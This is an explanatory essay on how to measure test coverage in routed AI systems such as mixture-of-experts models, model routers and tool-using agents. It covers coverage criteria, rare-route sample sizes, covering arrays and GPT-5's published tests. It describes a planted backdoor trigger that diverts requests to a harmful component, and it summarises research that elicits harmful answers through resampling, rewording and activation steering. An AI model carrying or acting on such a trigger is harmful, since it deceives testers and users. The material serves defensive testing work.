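# Test coverage for AI systems that route inputs between models, experts or tools

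## Routed AI systems and what test coverage means

In a routed AI system, a router selects the components that process each input. The router may be a trained network, a hand-written rule or a safety classifier that diverts certain requests. The components may be whole language models, sub-networks inside a single model, or tools such as a search engine. An input's route is the set or sequence of components that processed it. Developers use routing largely to save computation, because a routed system can have far more capacity than it uses on any one input.

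Routing also complicates testing because some behaviours are route-dependent, meaning they appear on some routes but not others. A test that took one route is therefore poor evidence about the rest, even if repeated many times. Software engineers encountered this problem long ago in ordinary programs, which also execute different code on different inputs. They measure it with coverage, which is the share of some list of items (lines of code, decisions, whole routes) that a set of tests has exercised.

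### Where routing happens

An office assistant might have three models and two tools. A router sends easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. A fallback model takes over when a classifier, a usage limit or a fault stops the chosen model from answering. Whichever model handles the request looks up facts with one of the two tools, a web search or a search of the user's documents.

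Some of the routing may happen inside a model. The fast model could be a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a single neural network whose layers each contain many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse form of this layer and, in one set of language-modelling experiments, used up to 4,096 experts, with four active for any input. The layer selected experts separately at each position in the text. A model with many such layers also makes a selection at each layer, so one prompt leads to many selections.

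The usual rule for these selections is top-k routing, which *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) calls the most prevalent mechanism. The router multiplies the token's internal representation *x* by a learned matrix *W*, which gives one score per expert. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The router keeps the *k* highest, rescales them so that they again add up to 1, and the layer runs only those experts and adds their outputs in proportion:

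$$s = \mathrm{softmax}(xW), \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i E_i(x)$$

Here *S* is the set of the *k* highest-scoring experts, *E<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *y* is the layer's output. Suppose a layer has four experts, *k* is 2, and the scores for a token are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The layer runs the first two experts with weights 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and does not run the other two for this token. Designs vary a little. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, gives a version that uses a sigmoid function instead of the softmax and treats the rescaling as optional.

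The sharp cut-off matters more to a tester than those variants. If the scores are 0.40, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.09, a tiny change in the context can replace the second expert, which carried nearly 40% of the weight, with the third. Shazeer's team called these jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" and reported no trouble from them in practice. But they were training models for average accuracy, not looking for a behaviour that depends on one expert.

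A model router works on a coarser scale, sending a whole request to one of several separate models. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe routers that choose a model for each request based on capability, cost, latency and safety. They point out that this choice also determines which safety training applies to the request. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, warns that an agent tested on one model may fail badly on another because the two models format tool calls or output differently.

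Here, an agent is a language model that routes between tools as it works through a task, deciding at each step whether to call a tool, which tool to call, or whether to hand part of the task to another agent. Lotfi and Karim observe that a single agent may make thousands of tool calls while a human operator reviews a handful of decisions. When an agent delegates to another agent run by someone else, it receives the result but no information about the model, memory or tools that produced it, so part of the route is hidden even from the developer.

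It is less clear whether these three kinds of routing also go wrong in the same way. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that they do, because routers select on surface features such as vocabulary, while the right choice depends on what the problem is about. For example, a router might send a finance question to a retrieval module trained on physics because the two fields share terms. The paper presents that case as a question for future work, so it is a conjecture about how routers err. The testing problem does not depend on this conjecture, because even a router that always chose well would leave some components idle on any given input, and tests on that input would reveal nothing about them.

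### Statements, branches and paths

A coverage criterion is a rule that determines what the tests of a system should exercise. Each item it specifies is an obligation, and coverage is the share of obligations that the tests have met. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, treats such a criterion as a set of rules for deciding whether testing is sufficient.

The three best-known criteria refer to a flow graph, a diagram in which each node is a stretch of code without decisions and each arrow is a possible jump from one node to another. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, define them as follows:

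- Statement coverage requires the tests to visit every node.
- Branch coverage requires them to follow every arrow.
- Path coverage requires them to follow every complete path from the start of the graph to its end.

Tests that achieve branch coverage also achieve statement coverage, and tests that achieve path coverage achieve both. In a routed system, statement coverage roughly corresponds to running every component, branch coverage to exercising every outcome of each routing decision, and path coverage to running every route.

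Leave the fallback model aside for a moment, and the assistant reduces to a program of two successive if-statements:

```
if the request is hard:
    use the reasoning model
else:
    use the fast model

if the request concerns the user's files:
    search the documents
else:
    search the web
```

There are four branches, two per decision. Two tests are enough to take all of them, one with an easy question about the user's files and one with a hard question about the news. Together they run both models and both tools, so a report would show 100% statement and branch coverage, even though the tests have run only two of the four paths.

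| | Document search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | first test, passes | never run |
| Reasoning model | never run | second test, passes |

Kansas State University's *Testing Branches & Paths* gives a numeric example of the same structure. One if-statement checks whether *x* + *y* is greater than 10, and the next checks whether *x* − *y* is greater than 10. The inputs (6, 6) and (6, −6) together cover every branch, but full path coverage needs two more inputs, such as (12, 0) and (4, 4).

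A fault could affect only the lower left cell of the table, where the reasoning model uses the document search. For example, the document search might silently cut off any query after 200 characters. The fast model's queries are short enough to fit, and the web search accepts the reasoning model's longer queries in full, so text is lost only when the reasoning model uses the document search. If a user asks for a summary of the budget files "leaving out the confidential folder", and the reasoning model puts that restriction at the end of a long query, the tool never receives it and the summary draws on the confidential folder. This fault remains even though every component and every branch has passed its test.

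A classic remedy is to test a subset of paths. In *Structured Testing*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Watson and McCabe (1996) propose testing a basis set, which has enough paths that every other path is a linear combination of them. Each path is represented by how many times it follows each arrow in the flow graph. A program with *p* two-way decisions needs *p* + 1 paths, which is three here. Their example also has two successive if-statements. The first adds 1 to a variable and the second subtracts 1, but the function should leave the variable unchanged. Testing with both conditions false and then both true covers every branch but misses the error. Any three of the four paths would expose it, because two of the four fail. In the assistant only one path fails, so a tester could choose the other three, test a complete basis set and still miss the fault.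 Watson and McCabe regard paths beyond the basis as in a fundamental sense redundant, but one of them may be the only path that exposes a fault arising from a particular combination of components.

Adding the fallback model back introduces a third decision, whether something stopped the first model, and doubles the number of paths to eight. Two tests can still take every branch. In one, the fast model answers normally and searches the documents. In the other, a usage limit stops the reasoning model, and the fallback model searches the web. Together, these tests run all five components but only two of the eight paths.

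Zhu and colleagues call path coverage, which requires tests to exercise every path, too strong for most programs, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. An agent that calls a tool, reads the result and then decides whether to call another runs such a loop, unless its developer caps the number of steps. Some of the items a criterion requires may also be impossible to exercise. Ordinary programs contain dead code that no input can run, and no general procedure can decide whether a given statement is dead. Similarly, when a combination of experts or tools has never occurred in a routed system, the tester may not know whether it is impossible or only rare. Criteria for agents therefore tend to use smaller lists, such as the agents, tool permissions and handoffs from which Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) derive test obligations in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural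 Coverage Criteria*.

### Three conditions for finding a fault

Even path coverage cannot guarantee that a program is correct, because a test can run faulty code and still produce the correct output. *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia (Praphamontripong, 2026), gives the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts at the second entry instead of the first. Given the list 4, 6, 0, the function runs the faulty line but still correctly returns 1. A test with the list 0, 4, 6 reveals the fault, because the function returns 0 instead of 1.

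The slides name four conditions for observing a failure, and *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults in code, lists the same four as necessary. The test has to reach the faulty code, the code has to produce a wrong internal state, the wrong state has to carry through to the output, and a check has to detect it. For route-dependent faults the middle two fold into one, which leaves three:

1. The test reaches the route.
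2. The test triggers the behaviour on that route.
3. A check notices the behaviour.

A single test must meet all three conditions. If one test reaches the route and another triggers the behaviour's usual cause somewhere else, the suite has found nothing.

In the assistant, a request reaches the route only if it is both hard and about the user's files. Many such requests don't trigger the fault, because the user sets no restriction or the reasoning model happens to put it in the first 200 characters, so the cut removes nothing important. A tester could run the route fifty times and record fifty passes. Even if the fifty-first request triggers the fault, a grader who scores the summary for accuracy will pass it, because the text is fluent and on topic and every figure in it comes from a real file. A check that compares the files the tool opened with the files the user allowed would catch the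 fault, but somebody has to think of that check beforehand.

Coverage measures only the first condition, whether tests reach a path. A suite with 100% path coverage has reached every path, but the figure doesn't show whether the inputs were the right ones or the checks were any good. Low coverage is more informative, because tests can't find anything on a route they never reached.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

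Testers can examine a routed system at two levels. A component-level test calls one model, expert or tool directly, without the router. A system-level test sends inputs through the whole system, as a user would, and the router selects what handles them.

*Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (Rosenblum, 1997) distinguishes the inputs that lead a program to use a given component from those that bypass it. It also distinguishes the inputs that the program actually sends to the component from those that the component could accept but the program never sends. System-level and component-level tests can therefore both fall short, because a system-level test may use an input that bypasses the component, and a component-level test may use one that the program never sends.

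Suppose the developers of the document search test it directly with 1,000 queries, all shorter than 200 characters because that is how people type. These tests reach the component, and the developers can check the results because they know which files each query should return. But the tests fail the second condition, because the long queries that cause the trouble come only from the reasoning model and no one thought to imitate them. Even a long query might pass if the tool's specification permits the cut, since a direct call involves no user request that the cut could violate. Rosenblum proves more generally that a set of tests can satisfy a criterion for a component taken by itself but fail the same criterion when it applies only to the inputs that the larger program sends.

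System-level tests have the opposite problem. Suppose a team sends 500 requests through the finished assistant from a test account that never reaches its usage limit, no request triggers the classifier, and no model fails. None of the requests reaches the fallback model, so the first condition is never met, and even an excellent score provides no evidence about that model. Such unexercised decisions are common in agent software. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined existing tests and found that they exercised no outcome for 62 of the 98 conditions that control how agents pass work around.

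Two long-standing axioms from Weyuker, as Rosenblum quotes them, describe this pattern: tests adequate for a whole program need not be adequate for a component inside it, and tests adequate for each of two parts need not be adequate for the two run in sequence. The document search and the reasoning model are an example of the second. Rosenblum fairly objects that both axioms establish only that such programs exist. They describe the worst case but not how often it occurs.

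As a compromise, a tester can run the whole system but override the router to choose the route. This easily meets the first condition, even for the fallback model, but it can create situations that never occur in use. For example, forcing a fallback model to answer a fresh question will not reveal faults that depend on taking over a conversation partway through from another model. Forced routes are therefore good for finding candidate faults, but testers still need an ordinary system-level test to establish whether users can encounter them.

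### What decides the route besides the prompt

In a system-level test the tester writes the prompt, but a router can act on a good deal else. In the example assistant the designer could make any of the following count:

- If the router reads the whole conversation, a short follow-up such as "and in euros?" may go to the reasoning model because the twenty messages before it were hard.
- Once an account has used up its allowance for the reasoning model, a prompt that went there in the morning goes to the fallback model in the afternoon.
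- Latency is among the criteria that Lotfi and Karim list, and waiting times rise when servers are busy, so a router that weighs latency may choose the fast model at noon and the reasoning model at night.
- A free account may have no access to the reasoning model, in which case a tester with a paid account exercises routes that free users never get and misses some that they do.
- The app may add its own instructions and tools to every request, while a call through the API (the interface by which other programs use the system) may name a model outright and skip the router.

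The last two are easy to overlook, because testers often find the API more convenient than the app and seldom work from a free account.

The number of available components can matter as well. *ADAPT* (2026) studied a router that passes a query to a specialist only if the best specialist's score is far enough above the median score. With a fixed threshold, the router let through a growing share of off-topic queries as specialists were added, presumably because the highest of many scores tends to be further from the median than the highest of a few. A query that matched no specialist in a small pool can therefore reach one in a larger pool, even though the threshold is the same. Adding a component can thus make earlier routing tests out of date even if the components they covered have not changed. Rosenblum described a similar hazard in 1997, in which someone replaces one part of a running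 system without the tester of another part knowing, and testing that was adequate no longer is.

In an MoE, the prompt alone may not determine the route either. The original formula of Shazeer and colleagues adds random noise to the experts' scores before picking the top *k*, to spread the load among them, so two experts with nearly equal scores can swap ranks between runs. Lotfi and Karim also mention "cross-batch routing dependencies" among the weaknesses of MoE models. A batch is the group of inputs that a server processes together, so in such a model another user's request could affect which experts run.

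Sending the same prompt twice may therefore run two different tests, and a tester who keeps only prompts and answers cannot tell whether this happened. Zhu and colleagues point out that the choice of coverage criterion also determines what the tester must observe. For path coverage, the tester must record the execution path itself, not just which statements ran. The equivalent for a routed system is a log of the route behind every answer. According to Lotfi and Karim, current frameworks for monitoring AI systems do not include that information.

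## How many routes there are and how many tests reach them

The example assistant has eight routes, few enough to test one by one. A mixture-of-experts model has far more. For Alibaba's language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers and 128 experts, of which 8 run for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) confirms that each layer has its own 128 experts, so the model has 6,144 in total.

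### Counting the routes of one model

The order of selection doesn't matter, so the router of one layer can choose 8 experts out of 128 in

$$\binom{128}{8} = \frac{128 \times 127 \times \cdots \times 121}{8 \times 7 \times \cdots \times 1} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12}$$

ways, or about 1.43 trillion. Each of the 48 layers makes its own selection, and the possibilities multiply to about 10<sup>583</sup> for a single token. These are nominal routes, meaning that the arithmetic allows them whether or not any input ever takes them. A suite of a trillion test tokens could run at most a trillion of them, so its path coverage would be below 10<sup>−570</sup>.

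A criterion with a shorter list is more useful, and one candidate is every pair of experts that could run together in the same layer. There are 8,128 such pairs per layer and 390,144 in the model. One token runs 28 pairs in each layer, so a suite needs at least 291 tokens to cover them all. If the routers chose experts uniformly at random, about 4,600 tokens, or a few thousand words of text, would have a 95% chance of covering every pair. Trained routers choose some experts more often than others, though, so the number of tokens needed depends on the rarest pairs. If a pair runs on average once in ten million tokens, a suite needs about 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of running it at least once. The criterion also leaves out another 18.5 million pairs whose two experts are in different layers.

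Most of the 10<sup>583</sup> nominal routes probably never occur. If nothing random affects the routing, a given context always produces the same route for its last token, so the number of routes that occur can't exceed the number of contexts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>580</sup> contexts of up to 112 tokens, which is fewer than the number of nominal routes. Very few of those contexts are text that anyone would write.

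A router that scores experts with a linear formula also can't produce every conceivable assignment of experts to inputs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, prove a limit on the number of assignments such a router can produce in a simplified mathematical model of an MoE. With four experts, two of them active, and inputs described by two numbers each, there are 6<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>78</sup>, conceivable ways to assign expert pairs to 100 inputs, but these routers can produce fewer than 10<sup>25</sup>. A real layer's router has many more adjustable parameters, so the limit only becomes restrictive on much larger sets of inputs.

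Other routes occur but hardly differ in what they produce. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model in the same family, with four experts per token instead of the usual eight. In one configuration, accuracy on 2,000 test items moved from 81.65% to 81.30%, a difference well within chance, but another four-expert configuration lost 4.65 percentage points. Even in the configuration that kept its accuracy, 99 answers went from right to wrong and 92 from wrong to right. Some of those changes may be random, but two routes with the same average score can still fail on different inputs.

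The number of routes is a poor measure of risk. A model with 10<sup>583</sup> nearly interchangeable routes could be safer than an assistant with eight routes, one of which leaks confidential files. How much a route matters depends on how often inputs take it and how often it then fails.

### Traffic shares and failure rates

Let *π<sub>r</sub>* be the share of traffic that takes route *r*, and *f<sub>r</sub>* the share of those requests that fail. The failure rate of the whole system is

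$$F = \sum_r \pi_r f_r$$

Suppose one route takes 0.03% of traffic and fails half the time, while all other routes fail 1% of the time. Then *F* = 0.9997 × 0.01 + 0.0003 × 0.5, which is 1.015%. Rounded to one decimal place, this is 1.0%, the same figure as if the rare route were as good as the others. With a million requests a day, 300 take the rare route and 150 of those fail, which is hard to notice among the roughly 10,000 failures on other routes.

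The formula also shows that the overall failure rate can change while every component stays the same. If the developer tightens a usage limit, or an outage diverts requests, the rare route's share might rise to 5%. The overall failure rate then becomes 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45%, more than three times as high. Regression tests on each component would show an improvement if the common routes now failed 0.9% of the time and the rare one 45%, but the system would still fail 3.1% of the time.

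Traffic shares also differ between users. Someone who knows what triggers a fallback can send only requests that trigger it, which makes the fallback's share of their traffic 100%. An average over ordinary traffic is a poor predictor of which routes such a user will reach.

### Sample sizes for one rare route

Consider again a route that takes 0.03% of traffic, a share that comes from a deployed product. A tester draws prompts at random from ordinary traffic. Each prompt misses the route with probability 0.9997, so 1,000 prompts all miss it with probability 0.9997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.74. In other words, roughly three out of four suites of this size contain no evidence about the route at all. For a 95% chance of at least one visit, the tester needs

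$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9997} \approx 10{,}000$$

prompts. One visit shows only that the route runs. Bounding its failure rate takes many more. If the true rate were 1%, then *n* independent tests on the route would all pass with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 clean tests on the route support the statement, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. A random sample contains 299 such tests, on average, only once it reaches about a million prompts.

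| Failure rate to rule out on the route | Clean tests on the route | Random prompts from all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | about 20,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10 million |

These figures hold only if the check detects every failure and none of the tests fail. If the check detects only half of the failures, the same 299 clean tests support a failure rate below 2%, rather than below 1%. To allow for one failed test and still claim a rate below 1%, a tester has to plan for 473 tests.

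### Sampling by route

The table shows what a tester gains by choosing inputs for each route separately. Running 299 tests on each of the assistant's eight routes takes 2,392 tests. If one of those routes receives only 0.03% of traffic, it would take about a million random prompts to test that route 299 times. Bounds that hold for all eight routes at once require somewhat more tests. A tester who knows each route's share of traffic can calculate the system's overall failure rate by multiplying each route's measured failure rate by its share and adding the results.

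Someone who cares only about the overall failure rate *F* has little reason to test a rare route separately. A route that receives 0.03% of traffic can add at most 0.03 percentage points to *F*, even if it always fails, so extra tests there barely improve the estimate. The case for testing it separately depends on how severe its failures are or how likely its share of traffic is to grow.

A developer can often find inputs for a rare route without much compute. If the router decides before any model starts to answer, the developer can run the router alone on a million logged prompts, pick out the 300 or so that take the route, and run the full system only on those. The router still has to process every prompt, but it may use far less compute than the models it routes to.

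This fails when the prompt doesn't determine the route. For example, a tester can't word a prompt to make a server crash halfway through an answer. In an MoE, the experts selected in layer 40 depend on what the previous 39 layers computed, so a tester has to run most of the model to learn the route. An outside tester usually has no logs to search. Overriding the router avoids some of these problems, but forced tests count towards the 299 only if their inputs resemble those that users send down that route.

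Without such inputs, the tester can still estimate an upper limit on the route's share of traffic. If none of *N* logged requests took the route, its share is below about 3/*N* at 95% confidence. For a million requests that is 0.0003%, which is also the most the route can add to *F*, as long as traffic stays the same. The Good–Turing method covers all unseen routes together. It estimates the chance that the next request takes a new route by dividing the number of routes that appeared exactly once in the log by the number of requests. This estimate soon falls to zero for an assistant with eight routes, but in a large MoE nearly every token might take a full route that no earlier token took. The estimate would then stay close to 1 however long the log became, so the tester would need a smaller unit than the full route.

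### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing, also called *t*-way testing, uses smaller units of this kind. It treats a system as a list of factors, each with a few possible values, and requires the tests to include every combination of values for every set of *t* factors. A covering array is a table of tests that meets this requirement, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and *t* is called its strength. The method rests on the assumption that most faults depend on the values of only a few factors.

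The assistant has three factors with two values each: which model the router picks first, which search tool runs, and whether something interrupts the first model so that the fallback takes over. Testing every combination takes eight tests, while a covering array of strength 2 takes four.

| Test | First model | Search tool | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Documents | No |
| 2 | Fast | Web | Yes |
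| 3 | Reasoning | Documents | Yes |
| 4 | Reasoning | Web | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations. Test 3 combines the reasoning model with the document search, which neither of the two tests that achieved branch coverage earlier did. But test 3 would still miss the fault that cuts off long queries. The interruption stops the reasoning model and the fallback model writes the query instead, so the document search never receives a long query from the reasoning model. The fault occurs only when the reasoning model and the document search are used without an interruption. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the last column gives an equally valid array of strength 2 that includes this combination, so whether pairwise testing finds the fault depends on which array the tester happens to use. Strength 3 guarantees finding it, but with three factors that means running all eight tests.

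The savings grow quickly with more factors. With two values per factor and strength 2, *N* tests can handle as many as

$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

factors. Four tests handle three factors, five handle four, and ten handle 126, a case in which testing every combination would take 2<sup>126</sup> tests, or about 10<sup>38</sup>. Higher strengths cost more, but for any fixed strength the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

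A tester can follow such a table only if they can set every factor directly, as they can with a browser version or an operating system. In a routed system, the tester can choose a free or paid account, a short or long conversation, and the app or the API, but the router determines whether a prompt goes to a reasoning model. To reach that model, the best a tester can do is write a prompt that seems hard and check the log to see where it went.

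The tester therefore uses the array to measure coverage instead of to plan tests. The tester generates prompts, records each route, and keeps the prompts that add a combination the suite lacked. Common combinations appear almost at once, but rare ones take many more prompts. By the sample-size calculation, a pair that occurs in 0.03% of traffic takes about 10,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Some combinations will still be missing at the end, perhaps because they are impossible. In ordinary combinatorial testing, the tester would list forbidden combinations in advance, such as a browser that doesn't run on a given operating system, but a trained router doesn't come with such a list.

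A sensible compromise is to vary the settings with a covering array and record the router's decisions. Settings often influence routing, so this should reach more routes than varying the prompt alone, but it does not guarantee which routes are reached.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) states that seeing an event of probability *p* takes on the order of 1/*p* random samples, and this applies to all these calculations. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and correcting for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a sample *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new distribution, the tester counts each failure as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1.

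Sampling by route is a simple case of this. Suppose half of all tests go to a route with 0.03% of traffic. Each failure there counts as 0.0003/0.5 = 0.0006 of a failure, and each failure elsewhere counts as 0.9997/0.5, or about 2. The corrected average is right for any split, as long as *q* is above zero wherever a failure could occur under *p*. If the altered distribution never reaches some route, the estimate leaves out that route's failures, and the omission can't be detected from the estimate itself.

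Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to the randomness in a model's answers, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if asked thousands of times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response to each. After 10,000 random responses per request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

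To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector was the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, had a judge model mark the harmful ones, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates matched brute-force estimates but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs the model's weights and a reliable judge, and they tested it only on single-turn requests to models without a reasoning stage.

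Other methods also start from one prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) edits a completion step by step and accepts or rejects each edit. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) always samples from the unmodified model but draws more samples from partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. If a router sends the prompt to the fast model, every sample these methods draw tests only the fast model. Within an MoE there is more variety, because each new token changes the context for later selections, but the prompt still limits the range of answers.

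Even without a router, rewording a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword nearly every request in 25 ways, much as different users might phrase it. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> with the worst rewording. None of their five models is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so expert selection can't explain the jump, but in a routed system a rewording can also change the route.

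Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate across prompts. For each prompt in a test set they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. The forecast assumes a regular pattern in the tail: after the transformation

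$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

the score *ψ* of the worst prompt among *n* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability *p* = 0.001, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability 0.01. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.07 at 10,000 prompts and 2.05 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.13. The forecast for a deployment of 100,000 prompts therefore includes one that elicits the behaviour about 13% of the time, even though no prompt the tester has seen did so more than 1% of the time.

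Jones and colleagues tested this mostly on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that sought instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test set, and a real one could be a million times larger.

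The main assumption is that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Routing makes this weakness worse, because the tail can belong to a component that no test prompt reached. Suppose the behaviour occurs only on the route with 0.03% of traffic. A test set of 900 prompts has a 76% chance of containing none that take that route, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about 27. If the test set has none, the ten highest scores all come from other routes, and a line through them describes the tail of those routes.

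Searching directly for the rare inputs is harder still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways to estimate the probability that a random input makes a model output a particular token, for probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Parulekar and Liu could check the estimates because earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs through the same models. For the rarest tokens, methods that searched over input text often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero, so a zero from such a search is weak evidence that no triggering input exists.

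Methods that worked on internal activations avoided the zeros but had other errors. One recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, and it overestimated the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, just as nine successive steps with a probability of 1/10 each give 10<sup>−9</sup>. It was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and the recombination method did better under scoring that heavily penalised underestimates. The tests used models with one, two and four layers and a single output token as the event, so they don't show that either method would work on a model with 48 layers of experts.

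### What outputs can't reveal

Even unlimited tests on ordinary traffic cannot show how an expert would handle inputs the router never sends it. Suppose an expert would behave badly on medical questions, but the router never sends it any. The system then gives every user the same answers as it would without that flaw. If the developer later retrains the router and medical questions start to reach that expert, the earlier tests will not have revealed the problem.

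Nguyen and colleagues study a related statistical question: how accurately an observer can reconstruct each expert's function from inputs and outputs alone. In their model, an output is a random draw around the prediction of one of the active experts. With *n* observations, the error in estimating the overall distribution of outputs shrinks roughly like √(log *n*/*n*), no matter how similar the experts are. The individual experts are harder to recover. Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two experts' predictions and *K* the number of active experts. The guaranteed error is then larger by a factor of

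$$\Delta^{-(2K-2)}$$

on the routing regions that occur often enough, where a region is a set of inputs that share the same active experts. With two active experts, halving the difference between them multiplies the bound by 4. With eight, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, it multiplies the bound by 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, making up for that factor takes about 270 million times as much data. These are upper bounds, so they show how weak the guarantee becomes, and whether an observer could really do better is an open question.

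Rare regions add a term to the error bound that grows with the square root of their total probability. If those regions hold only 0.03% of inputs, the square root is 1.7%, and the added term is still about 0.14 for two active experts whose predictions lie between −1 and 1.

The result is much better with a single active expert, because Δ drops out. An observer can then recover the function that the system applies to each input, even if some experts are identical. But this recovers an expert's function only on the inputs that the router sends to it. Nguyen and colleagues state that recovering every expert over all inputs is a different goal, which requires information about inactive experts.

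The individual experts in a language model are probably harder to identify than this theory suggests. The layer described earlier adds up the outputs of its active experts, so an observer can see at most the sum. With equal weights, experts that output 1 and 3 give the same result as experts that output 0 and 4. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, the outputs would cluster around two separate values in each case, and enough data would tell the cases apart if the noise is modest. When the outputs are summed, an observer can tell them apart only if the experts vary differently across inputs, and many layers process the sum before the model produces an output the observer can see.

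A deliberately hidden trigger is even harder to find, because someone has chosen it to defeat the tests. For example, a developer or an intruder could add a rule that diverts a request to a harmful component if the prompt contains a secret string of 128 random bits. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible strings, so a tester who tried a trillion every second for a century would have a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> of finding the right one. A cleverer search doesn't help, because a wrong guess produces the same output as a system without the trigger, and so doesn't show where to look next. Importance sampling also fails, because the tester can't make the right string more likely to be sampled without already knowing something about it.

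Statistical bounds still hold when someone has planted a trigger, but they can't rule the trigger out. A million random prompts without harmful behaviour show that fewer than about 3 in a million prompts from ordinary traffic set it off. But the person who planted the trigger can choose a prompt that activates it, and needs only one. To rule out such a trigger, a tester has to examine the router and the components themselves.

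## Deployed products that switch between models

Outsiders can rarely examine the router and components of a commercial product, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish some information about theirs: test results for individual models, rules for switching between models, and estimates of how much traffic a switch affects. The 0.03% share in the calculations above comes from one of their documents.

### What OpenAI tested before launching GPT-5

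In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a system of several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the system's safety tests, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that switches between them. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the request needs, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model handles the remaining requests. ChatGPT also offers a "pro" setting, in which the reasoning model runs extra computation in parallel.

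The published tests cover these parts unevenly.

| Part of the system | Results in the system card |
|---|---|
| Fast model and reasoning model | Separate results for each |
| Mini models, and a still smaller "nano" model | Standard safety results in an appendix, plus some results in the main text |
| Pro setting | Biology tests only |
| Router | None |

For the pro setting, OpenAI did not rerun the other safety tests because it regarded the reasoning model's results as "strong proxies". The card mentions the router only in the introduction and has no figures for how often the router chose the reasoning model, how often that was a poor choice, or how easily a user could steer it. A tester could not have measured these through the API, which gives direct access to the reasoning model and its smaller versions without going through the router.

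Some tests did run inside the finished product. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to sources such as a user's email, and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI also sampled the fast model's real answers in early trials. It found 69% less sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) among free users than with the previous model, GPT-4o, and 75% less among paying users. Both tests come closer to testing the whole system than a fixed list of prompts does. But OpenAI does not say which models answered in the connector tests, and the sycophancy figures cover only the fast model.

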